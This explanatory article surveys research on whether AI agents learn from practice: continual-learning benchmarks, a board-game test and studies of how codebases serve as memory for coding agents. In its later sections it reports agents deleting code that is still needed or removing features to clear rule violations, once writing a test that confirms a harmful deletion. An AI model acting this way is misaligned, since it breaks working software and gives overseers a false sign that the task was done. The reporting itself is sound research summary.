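AI labs change weights after release mostly by replacing one model with another. They also train new models partly on past conversations, where users allow it. For years, some labs have let customers pay to train a version of a model on examples the customers prepare. This can teach the model a house style, but someone has to assemble the examples and start each new round of training.

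The "dreaming" that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 rewrites notes, unlike the dreaming in Google's research, which trains weights. PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs* reports that Anthropic's feature made the task completion rate of agents at Harvey, a legal technology firm, six times higher. If so, the agents had been completing fewer than 17% of those tasks before, since a completion rate can't exceed 100%.

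When Google announced its sleep method to a wider audience on 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as "largely static" once deployed. As of early December, no leading laboratory is known to offer a general assistant whose weights keep learning from one customer's work. Cursor's models come closest among widely used products, but they learn from all their users together.

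## Tests of whether AI systems improve with practice

Most experiments with notes and weight updates compared a new method with older ones on tasks the new method's inventors had picked. In 2026, several research groups built tests that any system can take. The system works through a series of related tasks, and the researchers measure whether the earlier tasks help it with the later ones.

### Why an ordinary score cannot show learning

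An ordinary benchmark runs each task in a fresh session and reports the average score. Nothing carries over between tasks, so practice can't affect the result. Scores still rise as companies release better models, sometimes very quickly. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, gives an example on its author page *Benjamin Ou*. Within months, the best models went from barely beating the card game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. But a newer model can win more often without learning from practice, because it was a better player from its first game.

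A score that rises over a sequence of tasks may only mean that the later tasks were easier. If the last five of ten bugs are spelling mistakes, a coding agent will appear to improve even if it remembers nothing. Continual Learning Bench controls for this by comparing a stateful run, in which the system keeps its memory between tasks, with a stateless run on the same tasks. A hard task lowers the score in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the gain, which is the difference between the two scores.

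Asawa and colleagues also wanted a single figure for six very different jobs, so they divide each gain by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (r_stateful − r_stateless) / (r_max − r_stateless)

The first two symbols stand for the system's average scores in the two runs, and r_max is the highest average anyone could achieve. Suppose a system scores 0.30 when it starts every task from scratch and 0.45 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum is 1. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.70, or about 21%. The measure comes from education, where Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare physics courses taken by about six thousand students.

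The division gives systems that start out strong a larger gain for the same rise in score. One that improves from 0.90 to 0.93 has a normalised gain of 30%, although its score rose by only a fifth as much as in the first example. The division also magnifies the effect of luck on these systems' results. A chance rise of 0.02 adds 20 percentage points to the gain of a system that starts at 0.90, but less than 3 to the gain of one that starts at 0.30.

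### Six jobs with something to discover

A test of learning works only if the model doesn't already know what practice is supposed to teach. Asawa and colleagues therefore designed six new series of problems instead of combining tasks from existing benchmarks. The problems in each series share patterns that the agent isn't told about. Two or three specialists in each field then checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help in solving them.

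| Job | Problems | What an agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software project | 19 | How the codebase is organised |
| Querying a database | 40 | What the cryptic names mean and how prices are recorded |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | How different studies define and code the same things |
| Playing poker | 120 | Weaknesses in the opponent's fixed strategy |
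| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at each store |

In the database job, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused, so an agent that uses 3 scores 0.8. The agent spends much of its early effort working out oddities in the database. For example, the column that shows whether a purchase was verified is named "vrf", and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that assumes all prices are in cents will report a $20 toy as costing 20 cents. The database changes halfway through, and the agent then has to find out which of the rules it learned still hold.

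In the radio job, the agent keeps a list of the transmitters that use a band of frequencies. The true list stays the same throughout, but many transmitters go silent for long stretches, so the scans make it look as though the list has changed. The first 30 scans show mostly five wide channels, the next 30 begin to show four narrow ones as well, and the last 30 show the full set of 13. The agent should therefore keep its old entries and add new ones, whereas in the database job it should throw some old entries away. No fixed rule about how long to trust an old note will suit both jobs.

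### Plain context compared with memory systems

The simplest method, keeping all the earlier problems and feedback in the context window, produced the largest gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this method had a normalised gain of 25.4%, or about a quarter of the possible improvement. The table shows averages over five runs for most of the 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested. The score column uses a fixed scale on which 0 is the performance of GPT-5.4 with no memory of earlier problems and 100 is the maximum.

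| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain (%) | Score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 database | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | $18.30 |
| Everything in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Everything in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 10.2 | $49.60 |
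| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | $31.50 |
| Everything in the context window | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 8.0 | $7.60 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | $14.30 |

Gains should be read alongside scores. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad learned a fair amount, but it started so low that it ended only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with no memory. ACE did worse than its inventors' own tests would suggest. It cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model and gained less than half as much.

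Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, and for the notepad with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, but the evidence on Mem0 is much closer. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain matched that of plain context, and the margins of error were large, at 5.9 percentage points for Mem0 and 9.1 for plain context. On their public leaderboard, where the figures differ somewhat from the paper's, Mem0's gain is 22.4% and that of plain context with the same model is 18.9%. The tests also favor plain context because a series of 12 to 120 problems can mostly fit in a long context window, while several months of work in a real job can't.

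The gains varied widely between jobs. Claude Code achieved 65.1% on sales forecasts and 43.6% on the database, but averaged less than 9% on the other four. In the sales job, Sonnet 4.6 with full context improved by the third forecast and stayed at the higher level. In the database job, it gained mainly because the stateless run often scored zero and the stateful run rarely did. On patient survival, it scored close to zero in both runs. Specialists thought an agent could learn that job, but the tested systems seem to have followed misleading correlations between the studies.

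Asawa and colleagues also separated what a system carries into changed conditions from what it learns after the change. For the database, the gain on the first question after the change measures how well old knowledge transfers, before any new feedback arrives. The gain on later questions depends on adapting. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was best at transferring knowledge, and plain context and Claude Code were best at adapting. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, carried almost nothing useful across a change, so most of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

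Some systems held on to a wrong initial assumption about the database despite feedback. Memory software sometimes made this worse by saving a false generalisation, which then went into every later session. Systems that used plain context tended to rely too heavily on the latest problems and neglect older ones that were relevant again.

All of these results are for models released between December 2025 and April 2026. In early December the leaderboard still listed the original 12 systems, none newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, while other benchmarks on the same site already had scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It also had no human results, though Snorkel AI, which hosts it, is working on them for some of the jobs. Without them, nobody can say how close 25.4% is to what a person would gain.

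### Nineteen issues in one codebase

The software job is closest to how people use coding agents. The agent resolves a series of GitHub issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes, in one project. It runs commands in an isolated copy of the software, and its score depends on how few steps it needs. An earlier test of the same kind, SWE-Bench-CL, counted only whether each fix worked. Asawa and colleagues note that such pass-or-fail scores had become too high to show improvement.

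Access to earlier issues made very little difference for the top-ranked system, Sonnet 4.6 with full context. Its stateful and stateless curves overlapped throughout the series. By the tenth issue, a programmer new to a project spends less time finding things, because they know which folder holds the tests, how to run them, and which part of the program tends to break when another part changes. An agent that remembered as much should also need fewer steps.

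This is the expected result if the codebase already supplies most of what an agent needs, but the curves would look the same if the agent had ignored useful experience. With 19 issues and five runs, random variation could also hide a small benefit.

### Faster starts and similar results

If a stateful run produces no gain, the agent may have failed to learn, or the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by controlling what the tasks have in common. AgentCL, a 2026 test by Shu and colleagues, does this with streams of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. It tests an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned in several earlier tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentCL to support the point that keeping experience doesn't always help.

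Their own test has agents do small machine-learning projects. An agent receives some data and usually has half an hour to write code, train models and submit solutions, one of which it selects as final. A program scores every submission on hidden data, and the agent doesn't see the scores. Related projects come in streams of three to five. In the stateful run, the agent continues in the same session and folder, so its conversation, code and results carry over. In the stateless run, it starts each project with a new session and an empty folder.

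Projects in a stream have different answers but can be solved with the same approach. In one stream, the agent has to find the equation behind a set of measurements. Most of the equations have a symmetry that makes them simpler after a change of variables, such as replacing two coordinates with the distance from a centre. The stream also includes an equation without that symmetry, which tests whether the agent checks that the change of variables applies before using it.

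To measure efficiency, Qin and colleagues take the best score the agent has reached at each moment and average it over the whole time allowed:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score so far at time t) dt

where B is the time budget, and the score counts as zero until the first valid submission. Suppose an experienced agent submits a solution worth 80 points after 6 minutes, and a fresh one submits an equally good solution after 15, and neither improves on it. Over 30 minutes, the experienced agent averages 80 × 24/30 = 64 and the fresh one 80 × 15/30 = 40. The experienced agent is 24 points more efficient, but their final results are identical.

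All five agents were more efficient when they kept their experience. Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9, while Claude Opus 5 gained 7.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.1 and GPT-5.4 3.0. Experience saved the most time at the start, when Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner and Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6 minutes sooner. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the best solutions found with experience were ahead by 24.0 points on average. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average final score was slightly lower with experience, by 0.9 and 0.8 points.

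Some of the early lead probably arises because some fresh agents have nothing to submit yet. If they had no valid solution after seven and a half minutes on 30% of the projects, and would otherwise have scored 80 on those, that alone would create a 24-point gap. Producing a valid solution sooner is still useful to an employer, especially one who pays for the agent's time. But it is a smaller achievement than finding a better solution, and an agent can do it by reusing code from the last project.

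The differences between agents are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, three times, and its efficiency gains varied by up to 7.14 points. That is more than the gain reported for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4, and nearly as much as the gain for Opus 5. The results for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are large enough to trust. For the others, the best evidence of a benefit is that all five agents showed a gain. In the projects with artificial data, every agent except Sonnet 4.6 also had a larger advantage on each later project than on the first.

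A resumed session contains old code and a familiar folder as well as lessons, so Qin and colleagues ran another experiment to isolate the effect of the lessons. Some agents received notes that an agent had written about related work, some received notes shuffled so that they no longer matched the task, and some received no notes. The relevant notes changed what agents tried first and how they searched, but didn't reliably improve the final result.

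### Practising a board game

Epoch AI tests whether an agent gets better at one difficult activity by repeating it. The activity is Earthborne Rangers, a board game played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and it depends very little on judging distances or shapes. Epoch uses the first five in-game days, in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

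In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below one expert's score of 20. Newer models did somewhat better than the previous year's, but only because they started with higher scores.

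Much of the trouble came from a rule that an attentive player would notice in the first game. The player's deck of cards also serves as their energy. Attacks remove cards from the deck, and the day ends when it is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and can play about 15 rounds a day. A random player would lose 3.5 cards per round and last 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted 7.7 rounds, because they chased objectives and ignored the creatures attacking them. They were still doing this after thirty games of running out of cards early.

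The models also made poor use of their practice games, which didn't count and made up 80% of the total. Players build a deck before each game, choosing among 32 broad types, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck can achieve about twice the score of the weakest. A sensible player would try many deck types in practice, but every model used a single type for at least half of its practice games, and some newer models experimented less than older ones.

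Better notes alone would not have been enough. When Epoch gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The July models were therefore weak both at working out what to do and at doing it once told.

### What changed by the end of the year

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent now plays eight practice games and then two scored games, and the higher of the two scores is used. For most models, compaction starts at 250,000 tokens, and it happens several times in each game. The agent can therefore retain lessons from the first game to the tenth only through the summaries it writes at compaction and a folder of notes that it can read and edit at any time.

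To separate learning from existing ability, Epoch also tests the same model on two games without practice, telling it to score as highly as it can from the start. If a model completes 12 objectives after practice and 8 without it, its learning score is 4. This is like comparing stateful and stateless runs, except that an agent in the two-game test can still learn a little from its first game.

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, reviewed the benchmark in July. It praised the game as a test but thought the setup for notes and compaction kept models from showing their full ability to learn. It also found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch declined to make agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals, because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. At the time of the audit, every learning score was negative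 or indistinguishable from zero.

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two to three more. Epoch reports that more capable models now take better notes and learn more from them. The studies of playbooks and skills found little sign of this, but they used older models, and their tasks gave agents less reason to keep revising what they had written.

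The size of the context window still affects scores. Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower when compaction came at 250,000 tokens than when it could use about 90% of its window, while GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher. These differences equal 2.5 to 2.8 objectives, about as much as most models gained from eight games of practice. Epoch therefore let the Fable models keep the larger window.

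GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card that lets players largely avoid the difficulties of travel and lost energy. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch called this a legitimate approach but banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick. Finding such a trick can be a form of learning, but agents can look up any card before they play, so a perfect final score doesn't show whether Astra discovered the trick through practice. A model that completes all 21 objectives in its first two games also has no room to improve its score.

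Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5 isn't among them, presumably because its gain of five came in only one setting. This is fast progress, since models showed no measurable learning in July. These three improved without any change to their weights between games.

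The comparison with people comes from a small study. Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Epoch paid 15 people from its researchers' own circles $30 an hour, for up to 60 hours, to play the game through a text interface like the one the models used. Two dropped out. Epoch offered a bonus for a score of 10 or more, which it labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for 15 or more. It strongly discouraged participants from searching the internet.

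Epoch measures a person's learning by subtracting their best score in the first two games from their best in the last two, because a person can't forget the game and be retested without practice. Epoch notes that this may exaggerate human learning, because participants knew the first games didn't count, although none seemed to treat them as throwaways. If it does, the models are even closer to people than they appear. But some participants already knew Earthborne Rangers and had less left to learn, which would lower the average human gain, and in a group of 13, a few such players could make a noticeable difference. The description "almost as much as humans" is reasonable for this group, on this game, over about a working week of play.

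### From a week of practice to months of work

Nobody has run a controlled test on the leading models that lasts as long as six months in a full-time job, which is about 1,000 hours. Ten games take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, and a stream of five projects in Continual AutoResearch takes at most two and a half hours at the usual budget. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests cost more and take more time to check.

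There is some evidence on the effect of more practice, but it is out of date. For two months, Epoch also ran models for 18 games instead of 10, but it stopped in September because the extra games had little effect. This suggests that the models of the time did their learning early and then levelled off. It is not known whether Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 would do the same, which matters a great deal for a job like podcast editing, where the work continues well past the tenth episode.

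*EdgeBench*, from ByteDance's research arm Seed, follows agents through long runs on single tasks. Average performance traces an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale. In the steep middle of the curve, going from four hours to eight adds roughly as much as going from two to four, so each equal gain takes about twice as long as the last. *EdgeBench* also estimates that learning speed doubles about every three months across model generations. At that rate, a level that takes an agent eight hours to reach today would take half an hour a year from now. This is encouraging for Amodei's view that adaptation within a session can provide much of the learning a job requires, but an agent that learns quickly in one long run may still have to learn it all again in the next.

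Short tests also stop measuring improvement once models score close to the maximum. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model decides which strategy notes to carry forward and invented a shorthand for them that records where objects are, how they interact and which moves should come next. Writing and using notes is therefore no longer an obstacle when the world is small, its rules are exact and the game shows at once whether a move worked. Learning the podcast host's preferences offers none of these conditions. Software computes the score in all of the tests described here, so none of them measures whether an agent can learn what a particular person likes.

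They also provide almost no evidence about learning in the weights. Continual Learning Bench accepts any method, but its first 12 systems all store their experience as text, and so do the agents in Continual AutoResearch and Earthborne Rangers. Researchers could easily compute the gain for a model that trains between tasks by letting it keep its new weights in the stateful run and restoring the old ones before each task in the stateless run. They would also have to retest skills that the tasks don't use, because the gain would be just as high if the model became excellent at working with the database but lost some of its ability to write French.

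## What a codebase stores for a coding agent

Access to earlier issues barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Continual Learning Bench's software job, perhaps because the project's files already contained most of what it needed. Each time it starts, a coding agent can look up much of what a programmer learns in their first months on a project.

### One change in an unfamiliar project

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, repeating until the task is complete. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent that has never seen the program to take 5% off orders over €100.

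The agent first searches the files for words such as "discount" and "total". A new employee might have to ask a colleague which file calculates prices, but the search finds it in seconds. The agent then reads that file and the files that depend on it, and sees that the program stores amounts in whole cents. An employee who didn't know this could easily make a discount a hundred times too small.

Next, the agent looks for conventions. An existing student discount shows how the team names discounts, where it puts them and how it rounds amounts. The project's instruction file requires a test for every new discount. New employees usually pick up these conventions from colleagues' comments on their first few changes.

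The agent edits the code and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check what the main program does. One test fails, and the error message shows that an order of €102 no longer gets free delivery. The shop offers free delivery on orders over €100, but the new code subtracts the discount before checking the total, which leaves €96.90. An experienced employee would know that the shop goes by the price before discounts. The agent works this out from the failed test, swaps the two steps and runs the tests again. When they pass, it commits the change, which means saving it to the project's history with a short message.

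The agent has to look up most of this again in the next session. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites an average of about 4 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test based on real GitHub issues. Most of those tokens are input. An employee who already knew the project would skip much of that reading.

### What each part of the codebase records

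The shop's price cache, which keeps the supplier's prices for fifteen minutes, might appear in the codebase as follows.

| Part of the codebase | What it records | What it might contain about the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What the program does | The shop reuses each price for 15 minutes |
| Types and tests | What must stay true | Every product page shows a price |
| Change history | What changed, when, and often for what purpose | "Add price cache", with a date and a name |
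| Issue threads | Why people wanted changes | A customer's complaint about an outdated price |
| Documents and instruction files | How people want the work done | "Remove unnecessary code when you find it" |

Types are labels that restrict what kind of value can go where, so a program can reject a customer's name where a price belongs. Pull requests, in which a programmer proposes a change and others discuss it, often contain the reasons for the change.

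Most workplaces keep records, but few are complete enough for a computer to run. The shop's code calculates its prices, whereas an office manual can describe a procedure that everyone abandoned years ago. An agent can search all of the code in seconds. Version-control software such as Git keeps earlier versions, so the agent can see what a file looked like last year or undo a bad change. It can also find out within minutes whether a change broke a test, without waiting for a customer to complain about delivery charges.

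Written descriptions of code leave out much of what the code contains. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) had a model describe 11 source files and then rewrite each file using only its description. The rewritten files passed an average of 32% of the original tests, and four passed none. Arman and Molybog then developed better instructions for writing descriptions. When they withheld the source file an agent needed for an issue, a good description raised the share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could read the file itself, the description made no difference.

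Descriptions did help when they contained something the code didn't show. In one small program the researchers wrote, access rules were supposed to apply in order of priority, but the code used the first rule that matched. A weak model had to add a feature that respected the priorities. It failed all three attempts with only the code and succeeded in all three when it also had a description of the intended behaviour.

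### What happens when parts are missing

Tests appear to help agents modestly. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), researchers gave agents a small selection of existing tests relevant to each issue. One agent resolved 186 issues, up from 170, and another resolved 351, up from 325.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.0% of the time, and 72.7% when the project contained a test for that exact bug. When the researchers removed the change history and didn't set up the software to run, agents were much less likely to try to reproduce the bug before editing. The agents had been relying on the history and the working setup, but they often made unnecessary edits even when they had a passing test for the bug.

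Change history helps an agent find the files it needs to change, if there is enough of it. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) let an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, search up to 7,000 earlier commits and read summaries of the most frequently edited files. The agent's first five guesses included all the files that needed changing for 76.5% of issues, up from 71.6%. But in projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, the figure fell from 67.4% to 54.3%. That drop is based on only 46 issues, but it suggests that an agent can waste effort on old changes that have little to do with its task.

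A codebase's history is also more useful when it is recorded in small steps. If a change breaks a test, Git can search for the cause by running the test on a version halfway through the history, then halfway through the remaining part, and so on. With 16 commits, this takes four runs, but only if the program runs at every point. Coding agents tend to produce large changes that mix several purposes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, split such changes into small commits that each left the program runnable, then gave repair agents the resulting history and the commit the search had identified. One open-weight model's repair rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3%, and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. In one attempt, though, an agent kept reconsidering a correct repair because of a misleading commit message.

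The evidence on comments is mixed. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models trained on code with comments fixed bugs two to three times as well when comments were available. *Inside Out* (2025) summarises earlier studies that disagree. In one, missing comments made little difference but incorrect ones did substantial harm. In another, most models understood code better without comments. An out-of-date comment is hard to notice because, unlike a test, it doesn't produce an error.

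### Whether instruction files help

An instruction file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of every session. Most of these files contain build and test commands, style rules, and an overview of the project. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents. Four models attempted 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had already added an instruction file. Compared with having no file, model-generated files lowered the success rate on average by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p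 = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so it is only modest evidence that people write better files.

The generated files also raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%. Agents followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The project overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because agents could already find them by searching.

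*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no effect on success. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 attempts without a context file and 25 of 45 with one, and Codex passed 30 of 51 without and 29 of 51 with. The experiment was so small that it would often have missed even a 30-point difference. The paper is most useful for its close look at attempts that narrowly failed. In one, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly, a mistake that more project knowledge would not have prevented.

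One of Khatri's projects did have a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, which an agent couldn't easily learn from reading the code. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, though this result comes from only five tasks. The warning is the kind of thing a new employee learns on the first day by running the tests.

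Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found larger savings. They ran Codex on 124 code changes with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and median output tokens fell by 17%, although median total tokens hardly changed. They chose files that described the project's structure and conventions, used only changes of up to 100 lines, and didn't measure whether the results were correct. Those choices may explain some of the disagreement with Gloaguen and colleagues, but nobody has tested this directly.

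Repository guidance may work better if it is tested first. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks four times and solved significantly more with guidance refined through trials than with no guidance or a fixed set of notes.

Most of these studies count a task as solved if hidden tests pass. A team might care a lot that new code uses the team's own date functions, but following that rule usually won't change whether the tests pass. Instruction files could therefore be worth their cost to a team that wants its conventions followed, even if they don't raise the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that these files include only requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

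That advice is hard to follow because files tend to grow. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines in five months, with Codex writing all the code. The team tried one large AGENTS.md file, but it soon filled with outdated rules that agents couldn't tell from current ones. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to separate documents, and set up an agent to look for documents that no longer match the code.

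Deleting a rule without knowing why someone added it is risky. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) found that when projects rewrote their instruction files, they cut about three quarters of the text, and agents then met 4.5 percentage points fewer of the projects' requirements. The researchers suspect the resulting mistakes lead people to add rules again. They then had an agent shorten the files with a reconstructed reason beside each rule, and the result beat the projects' own rewrites by 6.7 points.

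### What the record leaves out

The reasons behind code can also be missing. Suppose the supplier announced its request limit by phone, and the programmer added the cache that afternoon without mentioning the call. The shop's tests use a simulated supplier that never refuses a request. An agent that finds the cache can read the code, the history and the complaint about an outdated price, all of which suggest removing the cache. The agent deletes it, every test passes, and the session ends before the real supplier refuses a request.

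Programmers write down many of their reasons, but often not where the next reader will look. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines 63 changes to open-source Java projects for nine kinds of reason. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need for it was more often in issues and pull requests. Two of the nine kinds didn't appear anywhere. One commit message was "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN is a feature for setting up secure connections). The explanation, an Android bug that could crash the program, was split between a code comment and two issue threads. Open-source contributors often live far apart and discuss their work in writing, so a company where people talk in person may record even less.

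In *Lore*, Stetsenko (2026) proposes recording the reasons for a change in the commit message, under fixed headings such as constraints, rejected alternatives and instructions for whoever edits the code next. In his example, which resembles the price cache, some login code deliberately reacts to a wide range of errors because another service reports expired logins inconsistently. An agent might reasonably narrow that range, so the message tells future editors to check the other service first. Stetsenko suggests a six-month comparison between a team that uses the format and one that doesn't, but hasn't run it.

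Agents also make mistakes they could have avoided by using the record. *RepoClean* (2026) asked seven models to remove obsolete code, and all of them broke tests that had been passing. Across 113 tasks, this happened in 115 runs. In one run, an agent deleted part of a program that other code still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that it was gone. The agent's test passed, but one of the project's existing tests failed and exposed the mistake, whereas the shop had no such test for the supplier's limit.

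Tests and other automatic checks protect only what someone thought to include. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had agents correct code that broke a project's rules. In 44 of 125 runs, Claude Fable removed the feature that contained the violation instead of repairing it. Sonnet did this in 31 runs and Haiku in 13. When the researchers added feedback that included a check for removed features, the numbers fell to 0, 2 and 7. It was obvious to people that the feature should stay, but the agents reliably kept it only when software checked for it.

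A codebase also often leaves out what users and colleagues want. The shop's bookkeeper might copy a column of figures from the order list into a spreadsheet every Monday. If an agent rearranges the columns, the tests still pass but the bookkeeper's totals are wrong. A human programmer who has lunch with the bookkeeper might know about the spreadsheet, but an agent would have to find it mentioned in a file.

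Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while running "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including knowledge in Google Docs, chat threads and people's heads. His team moves such knowledge into the codebase. The team turns reviewers' comments into documents, or into automatic checks whose error messages explain how to fix the problem. This works for a preference that someone can state, such as a limit on how long a file may be. Someone also has to notice that the knowledge is missing, and the shop would probably notice only after the supplier had started refusing requests.

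### When agents build on their own code

A codebase gets less useful as a memory if each session makes it harder to understand. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage and extends it at each later one. Every stage begins without the earlier conversation, so the agent's only memory is the files it wrote. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code, and later has to support more languages and more complicated searches. An agent that built the first version around the peculiarities of Python has to rewrite much of it.

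The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complicated. (A function is a named piece of code that does one job.) Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is roughly the number of decisions in a function, such as "if the order is over €100", plus one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 3, have a combined mass of 10 × 3 × √16 = 120. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 200/320, or 62.5%.

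Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% if tests from earlier stages didn't count. The agents never saw those tests, so they lacked part of the record that helped the agent in the shop.

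Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, against 0.34 for the GitHub projects, and a verbosity of 0.44, against 0.19. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but that comparison is rough because a step was a whole new stage for the agents and a sampled commit for the projects.

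Telling agents to avoid common kinds of bad code made their code better at the start but usually didn't slow its decline in quality. The instructions lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where the model passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Newer models don't consistently write cleaner code. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose slightly between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The study doesn't include GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

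It is less clear how much the decay hurts later work. Agents passed fewer tests in the later stages, but those stages may have been harder. To isolate the effect, Trivedi and Schmitt, who work for a company that sells code-quality tools, made a clean and a messy version of each of six codebases, with both versions behaving the same way. Over 660 runs, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded equally often on both. On the clean versions it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. These results suggest that messy code adds a modest amount of work, at least while the program still works and the tasks are of ordinary size.

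Bad examples may do more harm than untidiness, because agents copy what they find. An agent that sees a fifteen-minute cache for prices, with no reason given, might add the same cache for stock levels, and the shop would start selling products it no longer has. An agent in the next session would find two caches and could reasonably take them for a convention.

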